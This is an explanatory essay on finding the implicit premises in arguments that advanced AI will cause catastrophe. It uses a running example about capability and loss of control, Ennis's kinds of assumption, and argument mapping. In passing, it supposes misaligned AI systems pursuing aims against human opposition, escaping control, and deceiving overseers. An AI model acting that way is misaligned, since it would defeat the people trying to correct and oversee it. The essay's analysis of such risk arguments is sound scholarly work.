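# Making implicit premises explicit in arguments about AI catastrophe

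## What an implicit premise is

An implicit premise is an unstated claim that an argument depends on. Everyday arguments nearly always have one, as do arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Two people can agree with every stated premise of such an argument and still disagree about its conclusion, because only one of them accepts the unstated claim. Logicians have terms for describing this situation, most of them much older than AI.

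The running example is a two-sentence version of a common worry:

> AI systems will become far more capable than people. Therefore people will lose control of them.

### Premises, conclusions and validity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. The running example has one stated premise, about capability, and one conclusion, about control. "Therefore" marks the inference, the step from premise to conclusion.

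An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that all toasters are time-travel devices because all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device. The argument is valid even though both premises are absurd, because validity concerns only the step from premises to conclusion. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true, so its conclusion must be true. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A critic who finds a flaw in the running example therefore removes one reason to expect people to lose control, without giving any reason to expect that they will keep it.

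Arguments about the future are seldom meant to be valid. An argument is inductively strong if its conclusion would probably be true given true premises. LibreTexts' *Inductive Strength* gives the example of a line cook named Sam: line cooks generally have good kitchen skills, so Sam can probably cook well. The argument is decent even though Sam might turn out to be the manager's son, who has never cooked. Strength comes in degrees. A poll of 100,000 Seattle voters supports a claim about Seattle better than a poll of 1,000 does. A strong argument with true premises is cogent, but unlike a sound argument, it can have a false conclusion.

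The running example is not valid, because its premise can be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose AI systems surpass people at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and each system does only what its operators ask and stops when they tell it to. Perhaps nobody could build such systems, but the description contains no contradiction. Adding "probably" to the conclusion does not fix the argument. Whether greater capability makes a loss of control likely depends on what the systems would aim at and what safeguards people would keep, and neither is in the argument.

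Some published arguments do state the connection. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The argument is valid, so a reader who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of the premises.

Other arguments leave more unstated. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research report, contains what it calls the Human Fragility Argument. The argument concerns "prepotent" AI, which would transform the Earth in ways people could not stop. Its single premise is that humanity could not survive in most potential future states of the Earth. Its conclusion is that deploying prepotent AI, with no effort to make it safe, would probably bring about a state humanity could not survive. The premise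 alone does not support this conclusion, because a process can reliably produce a result that is rare among the possible ones, as a cook does when turning ingredients into dinner. The inference needs a further claim, roughly that the state brought about by a system nobody had tried to make safe would depend little on what people need. ARCHES comes close to supplying this claim when it describes the problem statistically, saying that the outcome depends on the distribution from which the technology comes and that safety work changes that distribution.

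### Enthymemes and Ennis's three kinds of assumption

An argument with an implicit premise or conclusion is traditionally called an enthymeme. An implicit conclusion is usually easy to spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example of a debate over whether to trust some witnesses. A speaker says that the witnesses are friends of the accused and that no friend of the accused can be trusted, and everyone present understands the conclusion that the witnesses can't be trusted.

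Implicit premises are harder to identify precisely, and almost all arguments have them. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* reports on two samples of real arguments, one from scholarly books and one from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. Having a gap between premises and conclusion therefore doesn't make an argument worse than most others, but it matters whether the claim that would fill the gap is true.

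The philosopher Robert Ennis drew up the standard classification in 1982. Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, discusses it using a textbook argument that can illustrate all three kinds: "The stone was an emerald, therefore the stone was green."

A gap-filler is an unstated claim that joins with the stated premise to support the conclusion. Here the gap-filler is "All emeralds are green." The two claims are co-premises because neither would support the conclusion alone.

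A backup is an unstated reason for believing a stated premise. For example, a speaker who says that a stone is emerald may believe it because a jeweller tested the stone and identified it. Leaving this reason out doesn't weaken the inference, but anyone who doubts the premise will ask for it.

A presupposition is a claim without which a statement would make no sense. *What Is Implicit?* (Helgesson, 2002) repeats Ennis's example, "Jones has stopped beating her husband", which presupposes that Jones used to beat him. On Ennis's account, roughly, a statement whose presupposition is false is neither true nor false. Other philosophers would call it false. Helgesson leaves that dispute aside and says only that the question of truth does not really arise.

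The running example has all three kinds of implicit premise. Its backups are the speaker's reasons for expecting AI to become so capable. Its gap-filler is whatever connects capability to loss of control. Its presupposition, which is easy to miss, is that people now have the control they would lose. A critic who thinks that commercial and military competition already drives AI development, with nobody in charge, would object to the wording of the conclusion before considering the inference.

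Ennis also distinguished the assumptions an arguer uses from the assumptions an argument needs. The two can differ. One speaker may privately believe that every intelligent being seeks to dominate, which is far more than the running example requires, and another may never have thought about the connection. An implicit premise is a needed assumption, so a critic can identify one without knowing what the speaker believes. But an argument also depends on countless things that nobody would count among its premises, such as the listener's understanding English. For that reason, Grennan notes, the philosopher Trudy Govier prefers the term "unstated premises" to the looser word "assumptions".

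Some philosophers doubt that gap-fillers are missing premises. Grennan objects that anyone who says "A, so B" is already committed to "if A, then B", and that "All emeralds are green" supports this commitment rather than serving as evidence about the particular stone. Writing the commitment down as a premise doesn't remove the need for an unstated one. "A; if A then B; so B" is a new argument, and whoever makes it is silently committed to its conclusion following from the enlarged premises. Hitchcock goes further and denies that there is any gap. On this view, some conclusions follow from their premises because of what the premises are about, not because of logical form, and people who reason this way are unaware of omitting anything because they haven't.

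These are serious objections to a theory of argument, but they make little difference to a critic's work. The argument about the stone is poor if many emeralds are blue, whether "All emeralds are green" is a missing premise, a support for the inference or a licence to draw it. Likewise, an argument from AI capability to loss of control is poor if the claim connecting the two is false.

### Catastrophe, takeoff and misalignment

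An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Some writers use a narrower scope. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, and sorts them by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Others include futures in which people survive without power. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out premise by premise, goes from power-seeking AI to permanent human disempowerment, and then has a separate premise that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The running example goes only as far as "people will lose control of them". People could lose control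 of some AI systems and later regain it, or lose control of systems that do little damage, so reaching "catastrophe" requires further premises.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks to society from AI, credits the mathematician I. J. Good with an early warning, in 1966, about rapid and recursive self-improvement. The worry is that an AI system able to improve its own design would produce a better designer, which would produce a better one still, and people might lose control in the process. Researchers disagree about how quickly this would happen. The running example doesn't specify how fast takeoff would be, so listeners who find it convincing may be assuming a takeoff too fast for anyone to notice and correct a mistake, while those who find it weak may be assuming that people would have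 decades to adjust.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes misalignment as the more prominent of two routes to extinction in the literature, the other being accidents and misuse, such as someone using AI to create a highly lethal pathogen. Misalignment can arise because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. It can also arise through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it in use. For example, a game-playing program that has always found the prize at the right-hand edge of the screen may have learned to run right rather than to seek the prize, and the difference will show only when someone moves the prize. Misalignment is distinct from capability, so the definition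 does not imply that a powerful system is misaligned or that a weak one is aligned.

TASRA begins its history of these arguments with the novelists Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, followed by the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In this century the best-known statements are books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), but there are also many blog posts, interviews, technical reports and academic papers. The form affects how much of the argument an author states. Carlsmith's report has room for even the modest premise that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems. An interview answer may have to fit into two sentences, and can end up much like the running example. Sceptics write under the same constraints. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas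 and Lajoie, opens with the warning that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with AI's present dangers. The warning depends on the unstated premise that the two concerns compete for the same attention.

### Why speakers leave premises out

Aristotle thought that speakers leave out premises for brevity when their hearers can supply them. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown. Grennan similarly says that people state what they think they need to persuade a particular audience, and supply the rest if someone challenges them.

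Leaving a premise unstated works only when speaker and audience share a background. In *Arguments IV*, a textbook chapter on hidden premises, a character named Avery says that Cal should go to jail for life because Cal killed Bob. Avery may find it obvious that anyone who kills should go to jail for life, but someone thinking of self-defence or of soldiers in a war will not. Arguments about AI also reach people who don't share the background of their first audience. A group that has discussed the subject for years may take it for granted that a capable system would resist being switched off, and may no longer notice that this is a claim. To a newcomer, it is the most doubtful part of the argument. Shared background can also shape a whole debate. According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), discussions of existential risk usually start by assuming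 that humanity will survive and then ask how probable a catastrophe is. Cappelen and colleagues start from destruction and ask what would prevent it. The starting point determines which side has to give reasons, yet people rarely argue for the one they choose.

Often, though, speakers leave a premise out without meaning to. *Argument Analysis* (2010), a University at Buffalo teaching note, observes that a missing premise can seem so obvious that people do not notice its absence, yet it can still decide whether the argument succeeds. *What is an Assumption?* (Delin, Chittleborough and Delin, 1994) offers a psychological model of how this happens, in which an unconscious assumption is a limit on what a person considers, not a sentence stored in the mind. Someone boiling an egg assumes that the stove will not turn into a wombat only in the sense that the possibility never occurs to them.

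If that is right, telling people to examine their assumptions should do little good, since they have nothing to look up. Delin and colleagues report two experiments that fit this prediction. In the first, in 1967, students tried the nine-dots puzzle, which asks for four straight lines, drawn without lifting the pen, that connect nine dots arranged in a square. Most people fail at first because they keep their lines inside the square. After one minute the experimenter told one group of 15 that they were making a false assumption that prevented a solution, and told a second group of 15 nothing. Thirteen people in each group eventually solved the puzzle, and the average times were almost identical. In the later experiment people worked through seven problems, and some were warned beforehand to watch for inappropriate assumptions. The warning did not help, and the slight differences favoured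 the people who had not received it. The groups in the 1967 study were small, its authors call it fairly informal, and puzzles are not arguments. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that people who sincerely resolve to question their premises will find them.

In most subjects, experience eventually exposes a false implicit premise. A diner can check a conclusion about Sam's cooking by tasting the food, and a pollster who never considered that respondents might lie learns of the mistake from the election results. An argument about AI takeoff can't be checked against earlier takeoffs because there is no record of any, and an extinction would leave no one to correct the reasoning that failed to foresee it.

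The lack of cases also weakens the most natural way of arguing about the future, which is to project past observations forward. ARCHES considers the reassuring argument that the conditions for human survival have held for as long as there have been humans, so perhaps they are easy to maintain. This inference needs the premise that the future will resemble the past in the respects that matter, which anyone who expects prepotent AI denies. Alarming arguments have the same problem. Inferring what AI would do to people from what people have done to other animals requires the premise that AI systems will resemble people in the relevant ways, such as having appetites that compete with the interests of others. No observed case settles either premise, so a reader assessing the arguments has to judge the premises on their merits, which is hard to do while they remain unstated.

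## Working out which premise is missing

An analyst identifies an implicit premise by finding where the stated claims fail to connect, then choosing a claim that connects them. Simple rules are enough to find most gaps. Choosing the claim is harder because more than one always fits, and the choice can make the same stated claims look sensible or foolish.

### Three rules for finding the gap

Before applying any rule, the analyst writes the argument as complete sentences and replaces each pronoun with what it stands for. The running example then has the premise "AI systems will become far more capable than people" and the conclusion "People will lose control of AI systems."

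The Rabbit Rule requires every significant term in the conclusion to appear in a premise. Austhink's *The Rabbit Rule* (2006), a page from an argument-mapping company's online tutorial, explains the name: a conjuror can pull a rabbit out of a hat only if somebody has put one in. "People" and "AI systems" satisfy the rule because they appear in both the premise and the conclusion. "Lose control" appears only in the conclusion, so a missing premise must mention it.

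Under the Holding Hands Rule (Austhink, *Holding Hands*, 2006), every term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise. "Far more capable than people" fails this rule because the example has only one premise. The No Danglers rule (Austhink, *No Danglers*, 2006) combines the other two rules by requiring every significant term to appear in more than one claim. The simplest repair is therefore to add a co-premise that contains both "far more capable than people" and "lose control".

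The analyst has to find the co-premise, because the rules don't supply it. Austhink's *Using the Rabbit Rule* (2006) warns that this takes thought and that a poor choice causes new problems. For example, adding "People lose control of AI systems that want power" gives "lose control" a partner, but "want power" now needs one, and "far more capable" still dangles. The rules can also miss a gap when a word changes meaning. If "capable" means good at science in one premise and good at overcoming human opposition in another, the premises don't connect even though no term dangles.

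### Three ways to fill it

One candidate is the bare conditional: "If AI systems become far more capable than people, people will lose control of them." Another is a sweeping generalisation: "People lose control of anything that becomes far more capable than they are." A more specific candidate is that the systems will have aims that conflict with people's, and the means to act on them. This one brings in new terms, so it takes three sentences to satisfy the rules. With it, the whole argument reads:

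1. AI systems will become far more capable than people. (Stated.)
2. AI systems far more capable than people will have aims that conflict with people's. (Implicit.)
3. AI systems far more capable than people will have the means to pursue their aims against human opposition. (Implicit.)
4. If AI systems have aims that conflict with people's, and the means to pursue them against human opposition, people will lose control of those systems. (Implicit.)
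5. Therefore people will lose control of AI systems. (Stated.)

The argument is now valid and has no danglers. Analysts often draw a reconstruction like this as a diagram, and some now ask a language model for a first draft.

Adding the bare conditional makes the argument no more persuasive. Anyone who doubted the step from capability to loss of control will doubt the conditional for the same reasons, and the conditional doesn't indicate where to look for evidence.

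The sweeping generalisation makes the argument look weak. Chess programs play far better than any person, yet their users close them whenever they like. A defender can answer that "capable" means capable at nearly everything, but people have never lived alongside anything like that, so no historical cases support or contradict the generalisation.

The specific version gives critics particular claims to investigate. One reader may reject line 2, thinking that developers can give AI systems aims compatible with people's. Another may expect conflicting aims but reject line 3, expecting operators to keep the systems away from the machinery and money they would need. A third may doubt line 4, because a system with conflicting aims and ample means might also have an overriding aim of accepting correction. These readers all reject the conclusion, but different evidence would change their minds.

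### The negation test

An analyst can test whether an argument needs a candidate premise by denying it and checking whether the argument fails. If the argument is as good as before, it did not need that premise.

In *Necessary Assumptions* (1999), Plumer gives a careful version of this test for the people who write the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A candidate premise passes if the stated argument cannot be fully cogent when that premise is false. In one test question, the argument is that a railway combining commuter and freight services serves neither group of customers well, so a railway must concentrate on one of them to succeed as a business. The missing premise is that a railway has to serve its customers well to succeed. If railways can succeed while serving customers badly, the stated premise no longer supports the conclusion.

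*Assumption and Must Be True Questions*, a guide from the test-preparation firm BARBRI, goes further and treats a false assumption as making the conclusion false. This is a mistake, because a railway that combines the two services might still fail because of the cost of running both.

The bare conditional in the running example passes the test, but so does the bare conditional of every other argument, so passing is uninformative. The sweeping generalisation fails the test because, if "capable" covers skill at a single task, chess programs show that the generalisation is false without refuting the worry about AI.

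Line 2, about conflicting aims, also fails. Even if AI systems never had aims that conflict with people's, people might still lose control by handing so many decisions to obedient systems that nobody could take them back. The five-line argument needs line 2, but the original two sentences need only the weaker claim that great capability leads to loss of control by some route. An analyst who adds conflicting aims to a speaker's argument is guessing which route the speaker has in mind. The guess is often good, because much of the literature concerns misalignment, but the speaker may reject it.

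Some textbooks use a stricter test: the stated premise and the denial of the candidate must together entail that the conclusion is false. Miller (2019), in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, proves that many candidates still pass except in extreme cases, even if neither the candidate nor its denial may settle the conclusion alone. Miller's method can produce a candidate that nobody would call the missing premise, such as "Either AI systems will become far more capable than people and people will lose control of them, or neither will happen and it will snow in Paris on New Year's Day 2040." Given the stated premise that AI systems will become far more capable than people, accepting this claim entails that people will lose control of them, and denying it entails that they will not.

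Ennis gives a less exotic version of the problem. "Mike is a dog, so Mike is an animal" seems to need "All dogs are animals." Ennis objected that an arguer could reject that claim and rely on "All dogs whose name begins with M are animals." Plumer replies that nothing in the argument makes Mike's name relevant. Its only evidence is that Mike is a dog, so whatever follows about Mike must follow about any dog. Context can therefore rule out premises that logic alone cannot. LSAC similarly tells candidates, in the official directions in its *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions*, not to make assumptions that are implausible or superfluous by commonsense standards.

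People do seem able to use context in this way. Plumer reports that 6% of 288 assumption questions tried out for the LSAT failed on statistical grounds, compared with 5% to 8% for three other types of question. But LSAT candidates choose from five prepared answers, while someone reading an essay about AI has to think of the possible answers first.

### Logical minimum or pragmatic optimum

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who developed a theory of argument called pragma-dialectics, called the bare conditional the "logical minimum". They thought analysts should usually attribute the "pragmatic optimum" instead, which is the most informative claim that would make the argument valid and that the speaker is committed to in the context. Their example is "Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman." The logical minimum is "If Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy", and the pragmatic optimum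 is "Real women are nosy." They rejected the minimum because it would credit the speaker with a pointless remark, since anyone who offers the argument has already made clear that the conclusion is supposed to follow.

*Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (Gerlofs 2010) defends the minimum by keeping both claims and treating the optimum as the reason for believing the minimum. Suppose Tony says Max can fly because Max is a bat, and Bob replies that Max's wings are torn. If the only missing premise is the optimum, "Bats can fly", Bob seems to be denying it, which is absurd. If the missing premise is the minimum, "If Max is a bat, Max can fly", and "Bats can fly" is the reason for it, Bob can accept the general claim and deny that it covers Max.

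The same arrangement clarifies a common reply to the running example. A critic may agree that agents far more capable than their controllers usually escape control, but deny that this applies to AI systems, because their controllers design them. More examples of escape would not answer this critic, who already accepts the general claim.

Hitchcock's procedure for finding the general claim is to write out the bare conditional, identify the terms that repeat, and replace them with variables. In the running example, "AI systems" and "people" both repeat, which gives "If x becomes far more capable than y, y will lose control of x." Hitchcock advised keeping the claim as general as the context makes plausible, which here probably means limiting x to AI systems and y to the people who build or use them.

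Even if no premise is missing, as Hitchcock later came to think, the argument is good only if the generalisation is acceptable for hypothetical cases as well as actual ones. For AI there are only hypothetical cases, so the useful question is whether people would lose control of far more capable systems under various conditions, such as if developers trained them differently or released them more slowly.

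For a critic, having something to assess besides the minimum matters more than settling what the minimum should be called. Govier (1987), in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that anyone able to judge the bare conditional could have judged the original argument directly. Gerlofs's version avoids this problem only because it adds the general claim.

### Charity and its opposite

The principle of charity is to interpret an argument in a way that makes it reasonable. Its main use is to prevent analysts from attributing a weak premise to an argument and then refuting it. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. A hostile analyst could supply the premise that anything no more dangerous than another thing should have the same legal status. Driving a car would then require no licence if it were no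 more dangerous than cycling. It is fairer to limit the premise to recreational drugs.

A critic of the running example can do the same thing by attributing to it the view that every intelligent being seeks to dominate. Likewise, when somebody says that people can control AI systems because they build them, an opponent can supply the premise "People can control everything they build" and point to computer viruses. This is unfair even when the argument is bad. Govier discusses an argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin for compulsory sterilisation, which moves from sterilising a woman after her twentieth child to sterilising her after whatever number population control requires. Govier calls the inference mistaken, but doubts that it is fair to attribute to Hardin a broader principle that is even easier to attack.

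Charity can also go too far. In Govier's *A Dialogic Exercise*, a character named Charmides wants to know whether conclusions are true, and so adds any plausible premises that would improve an argument. People now call this steelmanning. Another character, Lysis, wants to know whether a particular person has given good reasons, and so adds only premises that the person accepts or is committed to. Lysis complains that Charmides ends up assessing Charmides's own arguments under other people's names. Govier's view is closer to Lysis's. Plumer endorses a moderate principle that Govier proposed elsewhere, which is to presume that people are trying to give good reasons until there is evidence they are not.

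Both policies have their uses. A government deciding whether to restrict AI development needs the best case for and against, whoever first made it, while a reviewer deciding whether a book proves its thesis needs the argument in the book. People go wrong when they switch between the two, for example by refuting the weakest reading of an essay and concluding that AI poses no danger. An analyst can avoid much of this confusion by asking the author what they meant, when possible, or by publishing more than one reconstruction.

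### Valid arguments or defeasible ones

All the reconstructions so far have aimed at validity. Deductivism, the view that every good argument is deductively valid, leads naturally to adding premises until the conclusion has to follow. One attraction of this approach is that it moves all the uncertainty into the premises, where people can examine it. Govier objects that it makes every reconstructed argument equally good as an inference, so no argument counts as a fallacy. Adding premises can also be laborious. Govier tries to complete a short historical argument about Voltaire's common sense without using the bare conditional or a generalisation of it, and after adding five premises is still not sure that the argument is valid.

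Godden (2003), in *Reconstruction and Representation*, adds that many speakers never meant their conclusions to follow with certainty, so a deductive reading can attribute to them a stronger position than they hold. A valid argument with several probable premises can also have an improbable conclusion. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. But the claims that each ticket will lose together entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Similarly, each premise of the five-line argument could be probable without the conclusion being probable.

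The alternative is to treat many arguments as instances of defeasible schemes. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning, such as accepting a claim because an expert makes it. It is defeasible if new information can defeat the conclusion without showing that any premise is false. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which for expert opinion include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field and whether other experts agree. On this view, some arguments that seem to lack a premise are already complete. In *Incomplete Arguments in Legal Discourse*, Prakken found that many arguments in a Dutch civil dispute plausibly had an unstated premise, such as a statutory rule, but several others relied on defeasible schemes, such as appeal to a witness's testimony.

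Combining the two approaches is awkward. *Logic In The Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (2010) criticises van Eemeren and Grootendorst for filling gaps until arguments are valid while also relying on schemes that have exceptions. One of their examples concludes that Tom must have a terrible headache because he has drunk too much whisky, but this would not follow if he had taken a painkiller. Susanne Gerritsen had defended the theory by treating its schemes as special kinds of valid argument, but the paper replies that the theory's own examples do not look valid.

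For the running example, the choice affects who has to give reasons. If the argument is meant to be valid, the speaker has to give evidence that AI systems will have conflicting aims. If it is defeasible, the speaker can start from the claim that far more capable agents usually escape control, and a critic who thinks the systems' aims will be harmless has to raise this as an exception. But a defeasible argument relies on experience of the normal case. People know from experience that too much whisky usually causes headaches, while nobody has comparable experience of AI systems far more capable than people.

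That is a reason to try to make arguments about AI valid, even if the speaker had something looser in mind. Govier doubts that there is any point in doing so unless one thinks the argument was deductive to begin with, but here the attempt puts "usually" into a premise, where somebody can ask what supports it. Godden's warning still applies to the result, which is a tool for finding questions and should not be presented as a record of how certain the speaker was.

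### Where to stop adding premises

Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that the demand for explicit premises has to end somewhere. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. But he will not accept that the two sides are equal to each other until Achilles writes down a further premise, that if the first two claims are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this premise too, but then wants another saying that if all three claims are true, so is the conclusion. By the end Achilles has written down about a thousand steps, with millions to come. The same regress can arise in the running example because, as Grennan noted, writing down the bare conditional only creates a new unstated commitment.

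The usual reply, which goes back to Bertrand Russell and Gilbert Ryle, is that rules of inference are tools for reasoning, not premises. Govier concludes that leaving these rules unstated does not make an argument incomplete. Plumer, in *The non-existence of "inference claims"*, adds that the bare conditional is not a rule of inference, because a rule applies to any subject, while the conditional is about a particular one. In Plumer's view, a person who argues draws the conclusion without also claiming that it can be drawn, so there is no hidden claim to write down. The philosopher David Botting disagrees, holding that the Tortoise's extra premises belong to the argument and do no harm because they add no information. Plumer answers that an analyst can add such premises to a valid argument but never has to.

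So an analyst can stop adding premises once the conclusion follows by rules that nobody in the debate disputes, as it does in the five-line argument. A disputed claim still needs scrutiny, even if someone calls it a rule. Govier would not include in any inductive argument the general principle that unexamined cases probably resemble examined ones. But "AI will resemble earlier technologies in the ways that matter for safety" is a claim about AI that a person can reject while accepting induction everywhere else, so an argument that relies on it should state it.

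## Argument mapping and the evidence for it

An argument map is a diagram in which boxes contain claims and links show which claims support or oppose others. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, but van Gelder (2015) reports in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that it became popular only recently, after software made large maps less tedious to draw. Mapping an argument requires deciding which claims work jointly, which work independently, and what further premises the argument needs. Practising this could improve people's reasoning, and researchers have good reason to think that courses in argument mapping raise test scores. They know less about whether the diagrams themselves cause the improvement, and even less about whether mapping helps people judge forecasts about AI.

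### How to build a map

The conventions vary a little between programs. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes the ones Princeton students used in a program called MindMup. Each claim is a sentence in its own box. The conclusion goes at the top, with its support underneath, so a reader can find the reasons given for a claim in the boxes below it.

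A green bracket labelled "because" holds a reason, which can consist of several claims. The mapper puts claims under the same bracket when they are co-premises, meaning that each must be plausible for the others to give any support. Claims that support the conclusion independently go under separate brackets. A red bracket labelled "however" holds an objection, which follows the same conventions as a reason. A dashed border marks a premise that the text leaves implicit, and a thicker line can mark a stronger reason or objection.

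Beginners often get the grouping wrong. Twardy, in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, recalls that maps often showed where students were making mistakes, such as treating a premise that supports a reason jointly with another premise as a separate reason. The grouping affects what a critic has to rebut. "The stone is an emerald" and "All emeralds are green" together form one reason for thinking that a stone is green, and "The jeweller's catalogue lists the stone as green" is another. Showing that many emeralds are blue weakens the first reason but not the second.

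Students usually practise by mapping a short text by someone else. Van Gelder notes that this can be surprisingly difficult even for philosophers, since writers rarely say which of their sentences are premises. The structural rules for finding gaps apply separately to each bracketed group of premises. One such rule is that every significant term in a conclusion must appear in a premise.

### The running example as a map

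The map below shows a small debate about the running example. The first reason is the five-line argument from the previous section. Critics have raised two objections to that argument, and someone else has offered a separate reason for the same conclusion. Indentation stands for position on the map, and italics stand for a dashed border.

- People will lose control of AI systems.
  - Because:
    - AI systems will become far more capable than people.
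    - *AI systems far more capable than people will have aims that conflict with people's.*
      - However: developers can give AI systems aims that are compatible with people's.
    - *AI systems far more capable than people will have the means to pursue their aims against human opposition.*
      - However: operators can keep AI systems away from the machinery and money they would need.
    - *If AI systems have aims that conflict with people's, and the means to pursue them against human opposition, people will lose control of those systems.*
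  - Because:
    - People will hand AI systems so many decisions that nobody can take them back.
    - *If nobody can take those decisions back, people will have lost control of AI systems.*

The four claims in the first reason share a bracket, so a critic who refutes any one of them defeats that reason. The second reason would survive, because it doesn't require the systems to have conflicting aims or to overcome opposition. The objection "Developers can give AI systems compatible aims" appears on the map beneath one premise of the first reason, though in conversation it can sound like an answer to the whole worry.

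The objection also has a gap. Developers who can give AI systems compatible aims might not do so, because the method might be expensive or one developer might skip it to get ahead of the others. A complete map would therefore have a dashed box beside the objection, containing the claim that developers who can give their systems compatible aims will do so. A sceptic who hasn't thought about commercial pressure may be surprised that the objection depends on this claim.

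A mapper has to decide when to stop adding reasons. The stated premise about capability could have its own supporting reasons, such as recent progress in AI together with the assumption that it will continue. Adding them makes sense if somebody in the debate doubts the premise. Otherwise they make the map bigger and the disputed claims harder to find.

### Hoffmann's case for valid maps

Dashed borders show where somebody has found an implicit premise, but a map can look finished while other premises are still missing. To deal with this, Hoffmann proposed a stricter method called Logical Argument Mapping, set out in *Powerful Arguments* (Hoffmann, 2010). It requires every main argument, and any other argument that might be controversial, to be deductively valid. The mapper therefore has to supply an "enabler", Hoffmann's term for a premise which guarantees that the reasons given, if true,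 are sufficient for the conclusion.

Hoffmann claims that this requirement prompts people to reflect on assumptions that usually stay hidden. Someone who writes "AI systems will become far more capable than people" under "People will lose control of AI systems" can't stop there, because the argument isn't valid, and has to ask what else would need to be true. Since nobody disputes the logical form, people can concentrate on how the premises are worded and whether to believe them.

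An opponent of a valid argument has to reject one of its premises, so Hoffmann doesn't count a separate argument for the opposite conclusion as a refutation. Suppose a critic replies to the running example that people have adapted to every previous technology. The reply may be a good argument, but it doesn't identify a false premise in the original. According to Hoffmann, the two sides in such a clash are framing the problem differently because they hold different beliefs. Either side can make progress by finding the premise on the other's map that it would reject.

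A mapper can defeat the purpose by using the bare conditional ("if the reason is true, so is the conclusion") as the enabler. The argument is then valid, but the mapper learns nothing. Hoffmann's remedy is to keep breaking the reasoning into steps until the arguer finds every reason and enabler acceptable without further justification. This helps people who doubt the conditional. But a person who finds it obvious that powerful systems will seek power can stop early, and that person's assumptions most need examining. The conditional does still appear on the map, where someone else can question it.

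Hoffmann offers a worked example as evidence. Graduate students found an article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel extremely hard to follow. The article argues that people have no obligation of justice to remedy global economic inequality. Hoffmann mapped the argument, then revised the map several times, partly to simplify it and partly to answer objections. Each revision led to different objections. A map of the whole 34-page article had about a hundred boxes. Hoffmann at first thought the conclusion simply unacceptable but came to find the argument for it very strong.

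This is one person's experience of using a method they invented. Reading an article closely enough to draw it several times might change a reader's mind even if the argument drawn didn't have to be valid. The method is still promising, because in experiments by Delin and colleagues, warning people about false assumptions did not help them solve puzzles. A warning gives people nothing definite to do, whereas a mapper who has to produce a valid argument can tell when the job is unfinished. An experiment could compare warning with mapping by giving two groups the same arguments and counting the implicit premises each group finds.

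### Maps of the debate about AI risk

The best-known maps of the AI risk debate cover many people's arguments, so they have to leave out much more than classroom maps, which usually cover one author's argument.

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a diagram connecting disputed questions to possible disasters and to approaches that researchers might take. Several questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match any person at almost every economically relevant mental task. They include whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether current machine-learning methods can produce AGI without fundamental changes, and whether a system that tries to help its overseer will tend to correct small errors in its own aims. An arrow on the diagram means that one answer is evidence for another claim,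 not that the claim follows from it, so the diagram is looser than Hoffmann's maps or the ones students draw.

The diagram has separate boxes for two kinds of sudden progress that published arguments had often failed to distinguish. Capabilities might jump on the way to AGI, perhaps because of a new algorithm, or from AGI onwards, perhaps because the system improves itself. Either jump would leave people less opportunity to correct their course, but a person can expect one without the other. For example, someone might think that AI will reach human level gradually and then improve very quickly. Evidence of steady progress so far would do little to change that person's mind about what happens after AGI.

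The diagram also distinguishes two ways people might fail to prevent a disaster. In the first, an advanced system's failure is very hard to recognise or anticipate, perhaps because the system has an incentive to deceive people. In the second, the problems are visible and accumulate gradually, but at each step the economic benefits of using more AI seem to outweigh them. The five-line argument fits the first better, while the separate reason on the map above, about handing over too many decisions, is close to the second.

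Putting the links on a page let readers challenge them individually. One reader asked why an arrow led from goal-directed AI to people being economically outcompeted. One of the makers replied that they had not written down the reason in detail and, some months later, could not be sure what it had been. The maker then suggested a possible reason: AI systems competing with people are to some extent working against them, and pursuing goals makes this worse. An arrow with no reason attached leaves a premise implicit, and here even its maker had to reconstruct it.

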